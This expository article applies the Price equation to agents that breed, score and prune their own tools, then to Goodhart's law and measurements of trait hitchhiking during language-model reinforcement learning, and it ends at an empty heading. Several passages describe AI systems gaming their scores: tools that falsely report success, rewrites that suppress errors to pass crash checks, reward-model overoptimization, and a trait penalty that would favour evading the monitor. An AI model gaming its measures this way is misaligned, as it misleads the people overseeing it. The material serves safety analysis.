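# What selection favours when an agent breeds, scores and prunes its own tools

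## Generating, scoring and pruning, and the equation that tracks it

In computer science, an agent is a program that pursues a goal by taking actions and reacting to the results. Most agents use only the parts their programmers gave them, but some also make their own, such as a rule for choosing the next move, a short piece of code that reads a spreadsheet, or a note on how to do a recurring task. These agents try out their parts and record how well each one did. They copy or rewrite the parts with good records and delete many of the rest. Programmers have built systems like this for more than forty years, and the recent ones use language models (programs trained on large amounts of text) to write the parts.

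The process is a kind of breeding, and much of evolutionary biology's well-developed theory of breeding applies to it, because that theory depends very little on genes or animals. Any trait that correlates with frequent copying will spread through the agent's collection of parts, whether or not the designer wanted it or the agent works better for it.

A component is a part that an agent makes for itself and can copy, rewrite or delete. An agent's library is the set of components it holds at one time.

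### The loop, and four quantities in it

One round of the process goes like this:

1. The agent makes new components, from nothing or by altering ones it already has.
2. It uses its components on some tasks.
3. It records a number for each of them.
4. It copies or rewrites some components and deletes others.
5. It starts the next round with the library that remains.

A tool's intended value, score, retention rule and fitness are easy to confuse. Suppose an agent that answers questions about sales records has written a tool to convert dates. The tool's *intended value* is how much it contributes to what the designer wants, in this case correct answers that the agent would otherwise have got wrong. Anyone running the system may never count those answers. The tool's *score* is the number the system records and uses to decide what to keep, such as the share of test runs that finish without an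 error. The *retention rule* determines how scores, use or age lead to copying and deletion, for example by deleting anything that scores below 0.5, rewriting the top three tools, or dropping whatever has gone unused for thirty rounds. *Fitness* is the number of copies or descendants the tool has in the next round, counting itself if it stays, and is not a measure of quality.

A tool's score can differ from its intended value, which needs separate discussion. It can also differ from the tool's fitness. A leap-year tool may pass every test and still be pruned because no question required it in thirty rounds, so it has a perfect score and a fitness of zero. The same scores can also produce different fitnesses under different rules. If four tools score 1, 2, 3 and 4, a rule that keeps the top half gives them fitnesses of 0, 0, 1 and 1, while a rule that drops the worst tool and duplicates the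 best gives 0, 1, 1 and 2.

### What counts as selection

In *The Units of Selection*, the evolutionary biologist Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three principles, which are the usual checklist for natural selection. Individuals in a population differ, the different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates, and fitness is heritable, meaning that parents and offspring are correlated in how much they contribute to future generations.

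The principles don't specify a mechanism of inheritance. Lewontin noted that a population would evolve just as well if the correlation came from culture. Selection doesn't require scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use undergo selection if one divides faster than the other. Likewise, an agent with unlimited storage may never delete anything, but there is still selection among its tools if it copies some more often than others.

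The third principle needs correcting because a trait can spread even when fitness is not heritable, as Godfrey-Smith (2007) pointed out in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*. If tall parents have more children and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller, even if height no longer affects fitness after that. Offspring only need to inherit the trait. For a library, this means a copy must resemble its original more than it resembles a randomly chosen component, though the resemblance can be quite loose.

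George Price, an American chemist by training, expressed the idea mathematically. According to *George Price's Contributions to Evolutionary Genetics* (Frank, 1995), he worked on evolutionary genetics for only about seven years, from 1967 to 1974. In a two-page note, *Selection and Covariance* (Price, 1970), he announced "a new mathematical treatment of selection in general" and applied it to gene frequencies. A longer paper followed in 1972. Around 1971 he also wrote an essay on what selection is, with almost no mathematics in it. The essay was among his papers when he died in 1975 and was published twenty years later as *The Nature of Selection* (Price, 1995).

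The essay also applies to agents that prune without copying. Such an agent might write twelve tools, discard five and keep seven. Price observed that picking out a subset is the older meaning of "select", and that Darwin stretched it, since offspring are not a subset of their parents. To fit both meanings into one model, Price paired every item before selection with a "package" after it, and left the package empty if the item was not picked. A discarded tool then has a fitness of 0 and a surviving tool a fitness of 1. Price defined selection as any process in which the amounts afterwards are non-randomly related to some property of the items beforehand. Price (1970) had already applied the same formula to a case without copying. If a student's chance of passing a course depends on IQ, the formula gives the difference in mean IQ between the students who enter and those who finish.

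Godfrey-Smith defines evolution by natural selection, a narrower concept than Price's selection. His definition requires differences in reproduction, so it excludes pure culling, as in his test case of a population in which disease kills more of type B than of type A while nobody reproduces. He treats this exclusion as a decision about a grey area. Price's broader sense is the one that matters for the arithmetic.

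Hodgson and Knudsen (2006), in *The Nature and Units of Social Selection*, compared pruning with copying in populations of firms. Pruning alone reduces variation each round until one kind remains, or none, and the process stops. Imperfect copying can continue indefinitely because it produces new variants. An agent that only prunes its library therefore needs another source of new tools. Hodgson and Knudsen also warned that selection does not imply improvement. If a wolverine killed the fastest reindeer in a herd, that would be selection too.

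Rewriting looks less Darwinian than either, because a language model that reads a broken tool, works out what went wrong and fixes it is hardly making a blind mutation. Price's definition still covers this case, since it concerns only the transformation from one set to the next and allows that transformation to come from a natural force or from the preferences and calculations of an intelligent agent. Godfrey-Smith also admits variation that is "directed" towards what works, but adds that selection may then explain less of the result. The Price equation can quantify how much less selection explains.

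### The Price equation, line by line

Let z stand for any measurable trait of a component, such as its score, the length of its code or the number of other tools the code calls, and let w stand for the component's fitness. A bar over a letter means the average over the library, so z̄ is the average trait and w̄ is the average fitness.

A prime marks the next round, and z′ is the average trait among a tool's descendants in that round. Frank (2012) stresses in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* that the labels always belong to the ancestors. If the agent rewrites a tool beyond recognition, the result still counts under the original tool's name. If it merges two tools, each gets a fractional share of the merged tool. A tool written from scratch has no ancestor, so it is simplest to count the library just after the agent has added its inventions. The change within a lineage is Δz = z′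 − z.

Say the library holds n components. The next library has one entry for every descendant, so its size is the sum of all the fitnesses, which is n times w̄. Its average trait is therefore

z̄′ = (w₁z′₁ + w₂z′₂ + … + wₙz′ₙ) / (n w̄)

Multiply both sides by w̄. The right-hand side is then an ordinary average, over the old library, of fitness times descendant trait. The usual sign for such an average is E:

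w̄ z̄′ = E(w z′)

Replace z′ by z + Δz, which is the same thing, and split the average in two:

w̄ z̄′ = E(w z) + E(w Δz)

The aim is the change in the average, Δz̄ = z̄′ − z̄. So subtract w̄ z̄ from both sides:

w̄ Δz̄ = [E(w z) − w̄ z̄] + E(w Δz)

The part in square brackets is a standard quantity in statistics, the covariance of w and z. A covariance measures whether two quantities tend to be high together. For each component, take how far its fitness lies above or below average, take how far its trait lies above or below average, and multiply the two. Then average the products. If components with a high trait also tend to leave many copies, most products are positive and so is the covariance. If they tend to leave few, it is negative. Multiplying out (w − w̄)(z − z̄) and averaging gives E(w z) − w̄ z̄, the expression in the brackets. Hence

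w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

This is the Price equation. Gardner (2020) derives it in much the same way in *Price's equation made clear* and names the two terms on the right. The selection term, Cov(w, z), measures how the trait varies with fitness. The transmission term, E(w Δz), measures how the trait changes when the agent copies or rewrites components, with each change weighted by the number of descendants it affects. Frank describes the second term as covering everything beyond selection, even lightning strikes. Hodgson and Knudsen suggest that in social settings it can be read as an exploration or innovation effect, which fairly describes what an agent's rewriting is supposed to achieve.

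The derivation requires no assumption about how the copying works. The equation holds by definition for any two libraries whose members can be matched up, and biologists dispute how much such an identity explains. It also doesn't forecast anything, because one has to measure fitness again to find the covariance in the next round.

### Four tools

The four tools in the earlier example have scores z of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the rule drops the worst and duplicates the best. The average score is 2.5 and the average fitness is 1.

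| Tool | Score z | Copies w | z − 2.5 | w − 1 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | −1.5 | −1 | 1.5 |
| B | 2 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

The products add up to 3, and dividing by four gives a covariance of 0.75. If the copies are exact, the transmission term is zero, so the average score should rise by 0.75. The new library's scores are 2, 3, 4 and 4, and their average is 3.25, up 0.75 from 2.5.

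Gardner gives another way to read the 0.75. Any selection covariance equals the slope of the best-fitting straight line through a plot of fitness against the trait, multiplied by the variance of the trait, which is the average squared distance from the mean. The formula is exact even if the points lie far from the line. Here the slope is 0.6 copies per point of score and the variance is 1.25. The covariance would be zero if the tools all scored the same or if the score made no difference to copying.

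Now suppose rewriting damages the tools, so that every copy scores half a point less than its original. The transmission term is −0.5. The new scores are 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 3.5, the average is 2.75, and the net gain is 0.25. If each copy lost 0.75 instead, the average would stay at 2.5 in this round, even though the retention rule kept the better tools. In the next round, under the same rule and the same loss, it would fall to 2.25, because the tools now differ less in score and selection adds only 0.5. Godfrey-Smith discusses a similar case from the philosopher Robert Brandon, in which wealth raises fitness and runs in families, but average wealth never changes because children end up somewhat poorer than their parents. If a competent rewriter adds half a point to each copy, the transmission term is positive and the average rises by 1.25, with 0.75 from selection and 0.5 from rewriting.

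The transmission term also depends on which tools are damaged in copying. Suppose B and C copy perfectly, but both copies of D lose a full point. The average loss across the four original tools is 0.25, but the transmission term is −0.5 because D's loss counts twice. The new library (2, 3, 3 and 3) again averages 2.75. The transmission term is therefore not a clean measure of how well the agent rewrites. Godfrey-Smith splits it further into the plain average change, E(Δz), and the covariance between fitness and change, Cov(w, Δz), with w measured relative to its average. In this example, each is −0.25. He sees no principled reason to attribute the covariance to either selection or inheritance.

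The factor w̄ has had no effect so far because the library kept its size. It matters when the agent only prunes. If the agent keeps C and D and deletes A and B, average fitness and the covariance are both 0.5. Dividing the covariance by average fitness gives a rise of 1, which matches the actual change in the average score from 2.5 to 3.5.

Selection can change the library even when the covariance is zero. A rule that deleted A and D and duplicated B and C would replace half the library but leave the average score at 2.5. If z is instead each tool's squared distance from 2.5, its average falls from 1.25 to 0.25. Frank points out that z may be any such quantity, so a formula about averages can also track the loss of variety.

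The trait need not be part of the retention rule. Suppose the code of tools A to D runs to 20, 10, 30 and 60 lines. Under the original rule, with exact copies, average length rises from 30 lines to 40, so the covariance of fitness and length is 10. The rule does not reward length, but the best tool happened to be long. Biologists call it hitchhiking when a trait that does not itself raise fitness spreads because it occurs together with one that does. Price gave the example of a prospector who selects ore for its visible gold and also ends up with more silver where the two metals occur together.

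With four tools and noisy tests, a positive covariance may also be due to luck. Price's definition of selection excludes random picking because, he argued, a housewife who had bought "Selected Eggs" would object if she learned that someone had selected them at random. But the covariance is calculated the same way whether or not the picking was random. Godfrey-Smith's remedy is to say that selection acts on a trait only if differences in that trait partly cause the differences in fitness. Gardner's is to replace each observed fitness with its expected value over everything that might have happened. For someone studying an agent, applying either remedy means running the round many times, or deliberately changing the trait and checking which tools the retention rule keeps.

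### From gene frequencies to learning algorithms

Price counted trial-and-error learning as selection, and Frank has since taken the equation into machine learning. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, begins with a collection of alternative settings for a program's adjustable numbers, its parameters. Each alternative has a weight, and an update changes the weights, the settings or both. The parameters play the part of z. Frank writes the selection term as slope times variance, calls the slope the force and the variance the metric, and calls the transmission term the bias. With a noise term added, the change in the average parameter is

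Δθ̄ = Mf + b + ξ

where M is the metric, f the force, b the bias and ξ noise that averages out to zero. For the four tools with the half-point rewriting loss, M is 1.25, f is 0.6 and b is −0.5, which gives the familiar 0.25.

Frank then considers the limit in which all the alternatives lie close to one point. The slope becomes a gradient, the steepness of performance at that point, and other measures of curvature replace the variance. The formula then describes updates to a single set of parameters, which is the usual way to train a neural network. Stochastic gradient descent, the basic training method, supplies a force. Momentum, a carry-over from earlier steps, adds a bias. Adam, a popular refinement, also rescales the steps, which supplies a metric. Frank fits Newton's method and Bayesian updating into the same scheme. He acknowledges that the law is basically a way of dividing up change,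 and is valuable for the similarities it reveals. The law does not imply that a network in training contains competing copies of anything.

For an agent with a library, the more useful part of Frank's derivation is a condition on fitness. In the Price equation, fitness (w) always describes the actual change in frequencies. It equals relative performance only when the performance measure includes every force that acts on those frequencies during the period. If another process also affects copying, fitness no longer equals relative performance, and the average stops moving in the direction that would improve performance fastest. A cap on library size, an age limit and a ban on near-duplicates are all such processes.

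## When the score rises and the intended value falls

A retention rule selects on a component's score, s, but the designer wants its intended value, u. The Price equation holds for any numerical trait, even one that nobody records, so it also gives the change in average u. When copies are exact, this change is Cov(w, u) divided by average w, where w is a component's fitness, the number of copies it leaves. A round of copying and pruning therefore raises average intended value only if more valuable components tend to leave more copies.

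### Splitting the selection term

To separate the score's part in this from everything else, draw the best-fitting straight line through a plot of fitness against score. Each component's fitness is then a point on the line plus a leftover:

w = a + b s + e

Here a is a constant, b is the slope (the extra copies that go with an extra point of score) and e is the leftover, which averages zero. Put the right-hand side in place of w, and the constant drops out:

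Cov(w, u) = b Cov(s, u) + Cov(e, u)

The first part is the change in intended value that comes from its correlation with the score. The second part is the remainder, which covers the effects of selection that a straight line relating fitness to score doesn't capture. A cut-off contributes to the remainder because fitness jumps at the cut-off and is flat on either side. An age limit, a bonus for frequently used tools, and luck also contribute.

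The score has no such remainder, because the residuals from a best-fitting line are always uncorrelated with the variable on the horizontal axis. But they can be correlated with u.

Suppose fitness is exactly linear in score. Then e is zero for every component. The average score changes by b Var(s) and the average intended value by b Cov(s, u), both divided by average fitness. So intended value moves by

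Cov(s, u) / Var(s)

for each unit gained in score. The slope b has cancelled, which means that harder selection under a linear rule only gives more of the same. If a little of it helps the designer, more of it helps more.

### Four tools, now with intended values

Suppose tools A to D have scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and intended values of 1, 3, 4 and 2. C is the best tool, and D, the top scorer, is the second worst. D might be a date converter that never crashes because it returns today's date whenever it can't read the input. The covariance of score and intended value is 0.5 and each has a variance of 1.25, so the correlation is 0.4. Under a linear rule, intended value therefore rises by 0.4 for each point of score.

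Copy numbers of 0, 1, 2 and 3 follow such a rule. The library grows to six tools, the average score rises by 0.83 and the average intended value rises by 0.33. No linear rule can select harder, because A already leaves no copies and a steeper line would give it a negative number. Any rule that raises the average score by more than 0.83 in one round must therefore be nonlinear. The rules in the table are all nonlinear, and they all keep the library at four tools.

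| Copies of A, B, C, D | Change in score | b Cov(s, u) | Cov(e, u) | Change in intended value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1, 2 | +0.75 | +0.30 | −0.05 | +0.25 |
| 0, 0, 2, 2 | +1.00 | +0.40 | +0.10 | +0.50 |
| 0, 0, 0, 4 | +1.50 | +0.60 | −1.10 | −0.50 |

Dropping the worst tool and duplicating the best raises intended value by 0.25, and doubling the top half raises it more. Filling the library with copies of D raises the score the most but lowers intended value. The linear part of the change in intended value is largest in that case, but the remainder is negative and outweighs it.

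The sign reverses because the correlation of 0.4 is positive only because of tool A, which is low on both score and intended value. In the sum behind the covariance, A contributes 2.25 and the other three tools together contribute −0.25. Removing A raises both averages. After that, the result depends on how the score ranks B, C and D, and the correlation among those three is −0.5. The result of the strictest rule depends on the choice between C and D, which the score ranks in the wrong order.

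Gentle selection reaches the same result if it continues long enough. With exact copies, the drop-and-duplicate rule changes the library from ABCD to BCDD, then CDDD, then DDDD. The average score rises from 2.5 to 3.25, 3.75 and 4, while the average intended value goes from 2.5 to 2.75, back to 2.5, and then to 2. Both averages rise in the first round, so someone who measured them then would have good reason to continue.

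### Scores that rest on a few trials

D's score was misleading but steady. A score can also mislead because it rests on few trials. Suppose the score is the share of n test runs that succeed, and intended value is the success rate that the tool would show over endless runs. Let V_u be the variance of the true rates among the tools, and V_e the variance of a single run's result around the tool's true rate. Averaging n independent runs divides V_e by n, so the scores have a variance of V_u + V_e/n. The noise is unrelated to u, so the covariance of score and intended value is just V_u. The ratio from the linear case becomes

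V_u / (V_u + V_e/n)

When an agent keeps tools that scored well above average, the real share of their lead is the fraction that is genuine, on average. The rest is luck that won't recur when the agent uses the copies.

If V_u is 0.01, true success rates typically lie about ten percentage points from the mean. V_e is roughly 0.25 for a pass-or-fail run that succeeds half the time. With these values, the real share is 0.01/0.06, or one sixth, after five trials and one half after 25.

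Plant breeders use the same formula to decide how many plots to sow with each variety. *Estimation of the Optimal Number of Replicates in Crop Variety Trials* treats a real share of 0.75 as the sensible target, because further plots add less and less beyond it. Reaching it takes three times V_e/V_u replicates, or 75 runs for each of the tools above. Field data follow the formula loosely. In *Phenotyping replication strongly influences genomic predictive ability in sweet sorghum*, going from one replicate to four raised the share for grain yield, as estimated from genetic markers, from 0.198 to 0.536, from 0.364 to 0.576 and from 0.187 to 0.668 in three environments. From the single-replicate figures, the formula predicts 0.50, 0.70 and 0.48 for four replicates.

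An agent with a fixed budget must choose between testing more tools and testing each tool more times. Suppose it has 100 runs and keeps only the top scorer, and that both true success rates and noise follow a bell curve. If it tests 20 tools five times each, the winner scores about 46 percentage points above average, but only about 8 of those points reflect a real advantage. If it tests four tools 25 times each, the winner scores about 15 points above average, of which about 7 are real. The two plans produce almost equally good tools, but the winner's recorded lead is three times as large under the first.

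More trials only help if their errors are independent. If every run of a tool falls in an easy week, more runs that week won't reveal that the week was easy. *The 'algebra of evolution'* (Hajduk, Walling and colleagues, 2020) examines a natural case of this kind, using 26 breeding seasons of data on superb fairy-wrens, a small Australian bird. Among 3,808 nestlings, the heavier ones were more likely to survive their first four weeks out of the nest, with a standardized slope of 0.108. For the inherited part of nestling weight, isolated using the birds' pedigree, the slope was −0.025 (uncertainty range −0.19 to 0.107). Weight and survival both varied with year and hatching date, so good conditions had probably produced both heavy nestlings and high survival. The evidence is only suggestive, because the range for the difference between the two slopes just includes zero.

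The breeder's equation, the standard way to forecast how a population responds to selection, would have predicted that nestlings would get heavier over time. It assumes that the measured trait is the only cause of differences in fitness. But Hajduk and colleagues reported no sign that average weight was changing. The comparable check for a library is to rescore the surviving tools on tasks from a different period.

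### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

Economists and AI researchers call this family of problems Goodhart's law, after a 1975 remark about monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave it its popular form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial forms of the problem, and selection alone can produce the first two.

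Regressional failure is the noise problem, in which picking high scores also picks high errors. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this affects every inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone, and rates regressional failure as the easiest kind to deal with, by using Bayes' rule. For a library, that means multiplying each tool's margin over the average by its real share before comparing tools. If the average tool succeeds half the time, a tool that passed five runs out of five has a margin of 0.5 and an expected advantage of about 0.08. One that passed 20 out of 25 has a margin of 0.3 but an expected advantage of 0.15, so the agent should prefer it.

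In extremal failure, selection pushes into a range where the usual relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. That relationship may have been a simple fit to ordinary cases that was never right for extreme ones, or different causes may operate in extreme cases. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low once the wind is stronger than the gauge can withstand. *Embedded Agency* compares regressional failure to interpolating and extremal failure to extrapolating, and says the extremal kind is harder to anticipate because the change is sharp. The reversal among the four tools looks extremal, although with so few tools it could be due to chance.

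Causal failure requires someone to intervene rather than just select. For example, a teacher who alters grades raises the measure without helping students learn. In a tool library, copying and deleting are selection, while rewriting is an intervention, so causal failures show up in the transmission term. If an agent rewrites a tool to catch every error and keep running, the share of runs that finish without an error rises to 100 percent, but the answers are no better. A gentler retention rule would not prevent this, because the damage occurs during rewriting.

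The adversarial kind involves a second party with its own goals. The usual example is a story, perhaps untrue, that the authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people began breeding cobras. A tool library has such a party if whatever writes the tools has its own goals and can work out how the tools are scored. For instance, if the score relies on a tool's own report of success, a tool that deceptively reports success will be copied.

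### How hard one can select

These categories don't establish how much selection a given score can take before it becomes unreliable. More recent papers answer that in terms of the error, s − u, and especially its tail, meaning how fast the probability falls as errors get very large. Huge errors practically never occur when the tail is light, as in the bell curve. A heavy tail, as in a power law, makes them rare but possible, and a single one can outweigh everything else in a score.

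*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) examines the correlation between measure and goal among only the top scorers, assuming at first that the error is independent of the goal. With bell-shaped errors, this correlation shrinks towards zero, but extremely slowly. With power-law errors whose tail is thicker than the goal's, it becomes negative. The paper calls Goodhart's law weak when further selection is useless and strong when it is harmful.

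For heavy-tailed errors, they suggest keeping at least a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation across the whole population. Under this rule, a designer could keep as few as the top 49 percent at a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14 percent at 0.99, but keeping only the top 1 percent would require 0.99995. For bell-shaped errors, their corresponding limit at 0.99 is about one in fifty billion. A designer can therefore learn very little about how hard to select on the score from a correlation measured across the library. Under the heavy-tail rule, the four tools' correlation of 0.4 would not justify any selection.

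Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved related results in *Catastrophic Goodhart* about the average goal value of everything that scores above a threshold. If the error is independent of the goal and has a sufficiently heavier tail, that average falls back to the average of the whole population as the threshold rises, because almost all the extreme scores come from extreme errors. If the error has a light enough tail and the goal has no upper limit, the average keeps growing. They also examined two reward models, programs trained to score a language model's answers. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, which suggests, but doesn't establish, that the errors are light-tailed too. They thought the errors were probably not independent of quality.

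If errors don't depend on u, a more valuable component always has at least as good a chance of clearing a threshold as a less valuable one, so the expected average value of the components that clear it is no lower than that of the rest. Selecting on such a score may not help, but on average it does no harm. The four tools fell below their starting point because error and value were related, and the score overstated a poor tool the most. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed an extreme version in which the error has the thickest tail where the goal is lowest. Selection then drives the goal down without limit, even though the error averages zero at every level of the goal.

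Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, worked out two cases in which the goal and the error are dependent. In the first, both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the error. Among candidates that score above a high threshold, the average goal value then grows in proportion to the threshold, with the constant Cov(s, u)/Var(s), the same ratio as under a linear rule. They call this benign because the goal keeps improving even as its correlation with the measure disappears among the top scorers. If the error instead varies more than the goal and has a strong enough negative correlation with it, the ratio becomes negative and selection lowers the goal value from the start.

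In the second case, the error has a heavy tail and is largest where the goal is lowest, and selection drives the goal to its minimum. The goal falls faster if the tail is somewhat lighter, because huge errors are then so rare that they occur almost only on the very worst items. Tools scored by crash rate could easily behave like this. A tool that does less has fewer chances to crash, so the score may overstate value most for tools that do nothing.

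Goldilocks' Law, a theorem in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), concerns the amount of optimization. A sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a misspecified measure causes catastrophe, unless the specification contains an astronomical amount of information. But for any amount of information about the true goal, some proxy improves on the present state of affairs if the agent's capabilities are sufficiently constrained. In the table of four tools, the best result likewise comes at a middling strength. The theorem guarantees that such a proxy exists, but it doesn't provide a method for finding it or for knowing when to stop.

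### Traits that come along with the score

The split of the selection term works for any trait z that the score doesn't record, such as code length or running time:

Cov(w, z) = b Cov(s, z) + Cov(e, z)

When the four tools had 20, 10, 30 and 60 lines of code, dropping the worst and duplicating the best lengthened the average tool by 10 lines. The change associated with the score was 10.5 lines, and the remainder was −0.5. Breeders have long known about this kind of hitchhiking. In 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness alone, and within a few generations some had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails.

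*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes how a language model's answers could score higher without getting better. Informative answers may tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model may learn to treat length as a sign of quality. Selecting on its scores would then produce longer answers that are no better. The paper classifies this as causal Goodhart but predicts that it will behave much like regressional Goodhart. Under Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions it would not be causal, because nobody intervened on anything.

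OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes a related case, tracing a growing number of goblin metaphors in its models' answers to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes the company's audit, which found that in 76.2 percent of datasets the reward for that personality favoured answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" over answers to the same problem without them. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of goblin mentions. Within the Nerdy condition, the goblins were not hitchhiking, because they raised the score themselves. They also spread to answers outside it, where that reward did not apply.

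### Measuring the covariance while a model trains

In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) measured the Price equation's terms during reinforcement learning. In this stage of training, a language model produces answers, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce answers like the well-rewarded ones. They used GRPO, a training method that draws several answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average.

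The population in this study is the set of answers a model might give, each weighted by its probability, rather than a library of stored tools. An answer's fitness, w, is its probability after an update divided by its probability before, which averages exactly 1. The change in the average level of a trait, z, is then Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz), as for a library. A trait that can be read from the text, such as whether an answer agrees with the user, does not change for a given answer when the model is updated, so the transmission term, E(wΔz), is zero.

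Copying one tool doesn't change the code of the others, but a model's answers all depend on the same parameters, so an update that favours one answer also shifts many others. In the two experiments with language models, the team measured traits on questions held out from training. Training never rewarded any answer to these questions, so the probabilities of those answers changed only because of what the model learned from other material.

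The first experiment was a simulation without a language model. It had 512 prompts with 16 possible actions each, so each of the 8,192 pairs could have its own entry in a table. Each pair had a hidden quality, which determined its chance of a reward, and either had or lacked a trait that did not affect the reward. The team varied how common the trait was and how strongly it was correlated with quality, then trained for 2,000 updates. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative. This is hitchhiking in the strict sense, because the trait itself had no effect on reward. Reward followed the same course in every setting. When calculated over all pairs, the Price equation exactly reproduced how the trait's frequency changed. An estimate from at least 64 sampled pairs per update ended within 0.0052 of the true value.

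The second experiment used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model from Alibaba. It answered arithmetic questions with four options. In five conditions, each question came with a hint such as "My guess is B", which was right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 percent of the time, depending on the condition. A sixth condition had no hints. Only correct answers earned a reward. Each condition had three runs of 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight answers to each question.

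To measure how far the model followed hints, Soubki and colleagues paired each of 512 fixed questions with two different wrong hints. The measure is how often the model gave a wrong answer when the hint named it, minus how often it gave that same answer when the hint named the other wrong one. A model that ignores hints scores 0 and one that always copies them scores 1. The model ended up following almost every wrong hint in one of the three runs with hints that were 50 percent accurate, and in two of three at both 75 and 90 percent. At 10 and 25 percent, and without hints, the measure stayed near zero. When trained without hints, the model reached 99 percent accuracy on questions shown without them, so it could learn the arithmetic. In every condition, the final change calculated from the Price equation, averaged over runs, was within 0.016 of the change measured directly.

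Soubki and colleagues count any trait as a hitchhiker if the reward function doesn't explicitly target it and its average covariance with fitness isn't zero. This definition can include traits that increase reward. With four options, copying the hint beats guessing when hints are right more than 25 percent of the time, and copying took over only under those conditions. Following hints was therefore a shortcut that increased reward during training, which makes it closer to a misleading score than to floppy ears. Hint accuracy alone didn't determine the outcome, since runs with the same reward and the same hint accuracy also diverged.

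The third experiment tracked traits inside a model. The team trained Qwen3.5-2B-Base on grade-school word problems and applied a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into many separate features, to layer 12 of its 24 layers. From 32,768 features they chose the five most positively correlated with correct answers, the five most negatively correlated, and five with almost no correlation. They trained only the layers after the twelfth, so that a given text would always produce the same feature values and the transmission term would again be zero.

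Over 20 updates, the positively correlated features generally rose and the negatively correlated ones generally fell. Most of this change happened in the first three to five updates, although accuracy on the training questions kept improving after that. The near-zero features mostly stayed near their starting levels. For the ten correlated features, the predicted and measured changes at each update had a correlation of 0.98, with a slope of 1.02.

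Those figures are weaker evidence for the theory than they seem. When the transmission term is zero, the covariance equals the change by definition, so only sampling error can separate the two numbers. Calculating the covariance also requires the updated model. The experiments do show that a few hundred to a thousand sampled answers per update are enough to estimate the covariance in a real language model, which wasn't obvious because the probability ratios can vary enormously.

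That variation caused trouble when the team trained all the layers, which allowed the features of a given text to change too. They mostly compared versions of the model three updates apart. Over the first interval, the 512 sampled answers carried only as much information as 6 to 12 equally weighted ones. Predictions and measurements still agreed, with a correlation of 0.999, or 0.90 without the first interval, which contained the largest changes. Transmission was now substantial for some features. Its average size was 55 percent of the observed change for the positively correlated features and 2 percent for the negatively correlated ones.

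In that experiment, the average level of one feature fell by about 0.05 over the first three updates in all three runs. Selection raised it by about 0.10, because the model came to favour answers in which the feature was strong. Transmission lowered it by about 0.15, because the same texts now produced weaker values. A fresh set of samples confirmed the direction of both effects. Someone who tracked only the average, without measuring the two terms separately, would have wrongly concluded that training selected against the feature.

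Soubki and colleagues present the equation as a way to account for changes between two versions of a model. Forecasting a whole run would require further assumptions about how the model and the trait develop. Their models were small and their runs short, and they concede that freezing layers may be impractical in realistic training. An internal feature can also drift, so a fixed measurement of it gradually tracks something else. They recommend monitoring unwanted traits throughout training, and suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward when one begins to spread. This penalty would make the measured trait part of the score, so selection would favour answers in which the measurement misses the trait.

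## Selection among an agent's parts and selection among agents

Some tools help the rest of the library but may lower their own scores by doing so. A tool that checks other tools' input makes all of them more reliable, but the extra running time may count against it. Whether such a tool spreads depends on what selection acts on. Selection may act on both agents and tools, as when someone who runs many agents copies the most successful ones whole while each agent goes on pruning its own tools. Price handled this kind of nested selection in his 1972 paper by applying his equation twice.

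### The two-level equation

Take several agents with the same number of tools each. (If the numbers differ, each agent counts in proportion to its number of tools.) For agent k, let W_k be the average fitness of its tools and Z_k their average trait. The Price equation holds for any population, so it holds for the agents:

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(W, Z) + E(W ΔZ)

Here ΔZ is the change in the average trait inside one agent. That change comes from copying, pruning and rewriting in the agent's own library, and the Price equation for that library describes it:

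W_k ΔZ_k = Cov_k(w, z) + E_k(w Δz)

The subscript k means that the calculation covers only the tools of agent k. Putting this into the agents' equation gives

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(W, Z) + E[Cov_k(w, z)] + E(w Δz)

Cov(W, Z) measures between-agent selection. It is positive if agents with a high average trait also leave many copies per tool. E[Cov_k(w, z)] measures within-agent selection as the covariance inside each library, averaged over the agents. E(w Δz) is the transmission term, which is zero when copies are exact. A change that counts as transmission for the agents is therefore partly selection among their tools.

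W counts tools rather than agents, so it is the same for an agent that doubles its library as for an agent that someone duplicates. Bourrat (2024), in *Independence and the Levels of Selection*, discusses the two corresponding ways to define a group's fitness in biology, by counting its offspring individuals or its offspring groups. He argues that the two measures can't diverge for long if groups have a maximum size, because a group then has to produce more groups to leave many more individuals.

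In *From Firms to Computation*, Harré (2025) applies the two-level equation to firms that employ both people and AI agents. He gives each kind its own within-firm term and adds cross terms that pair the fitness of one kind with the performance of the other. The derivation above doesn't produce cross terms, because it always pairs a member's fitness with that member's own trait.

### Eight tools in two agents

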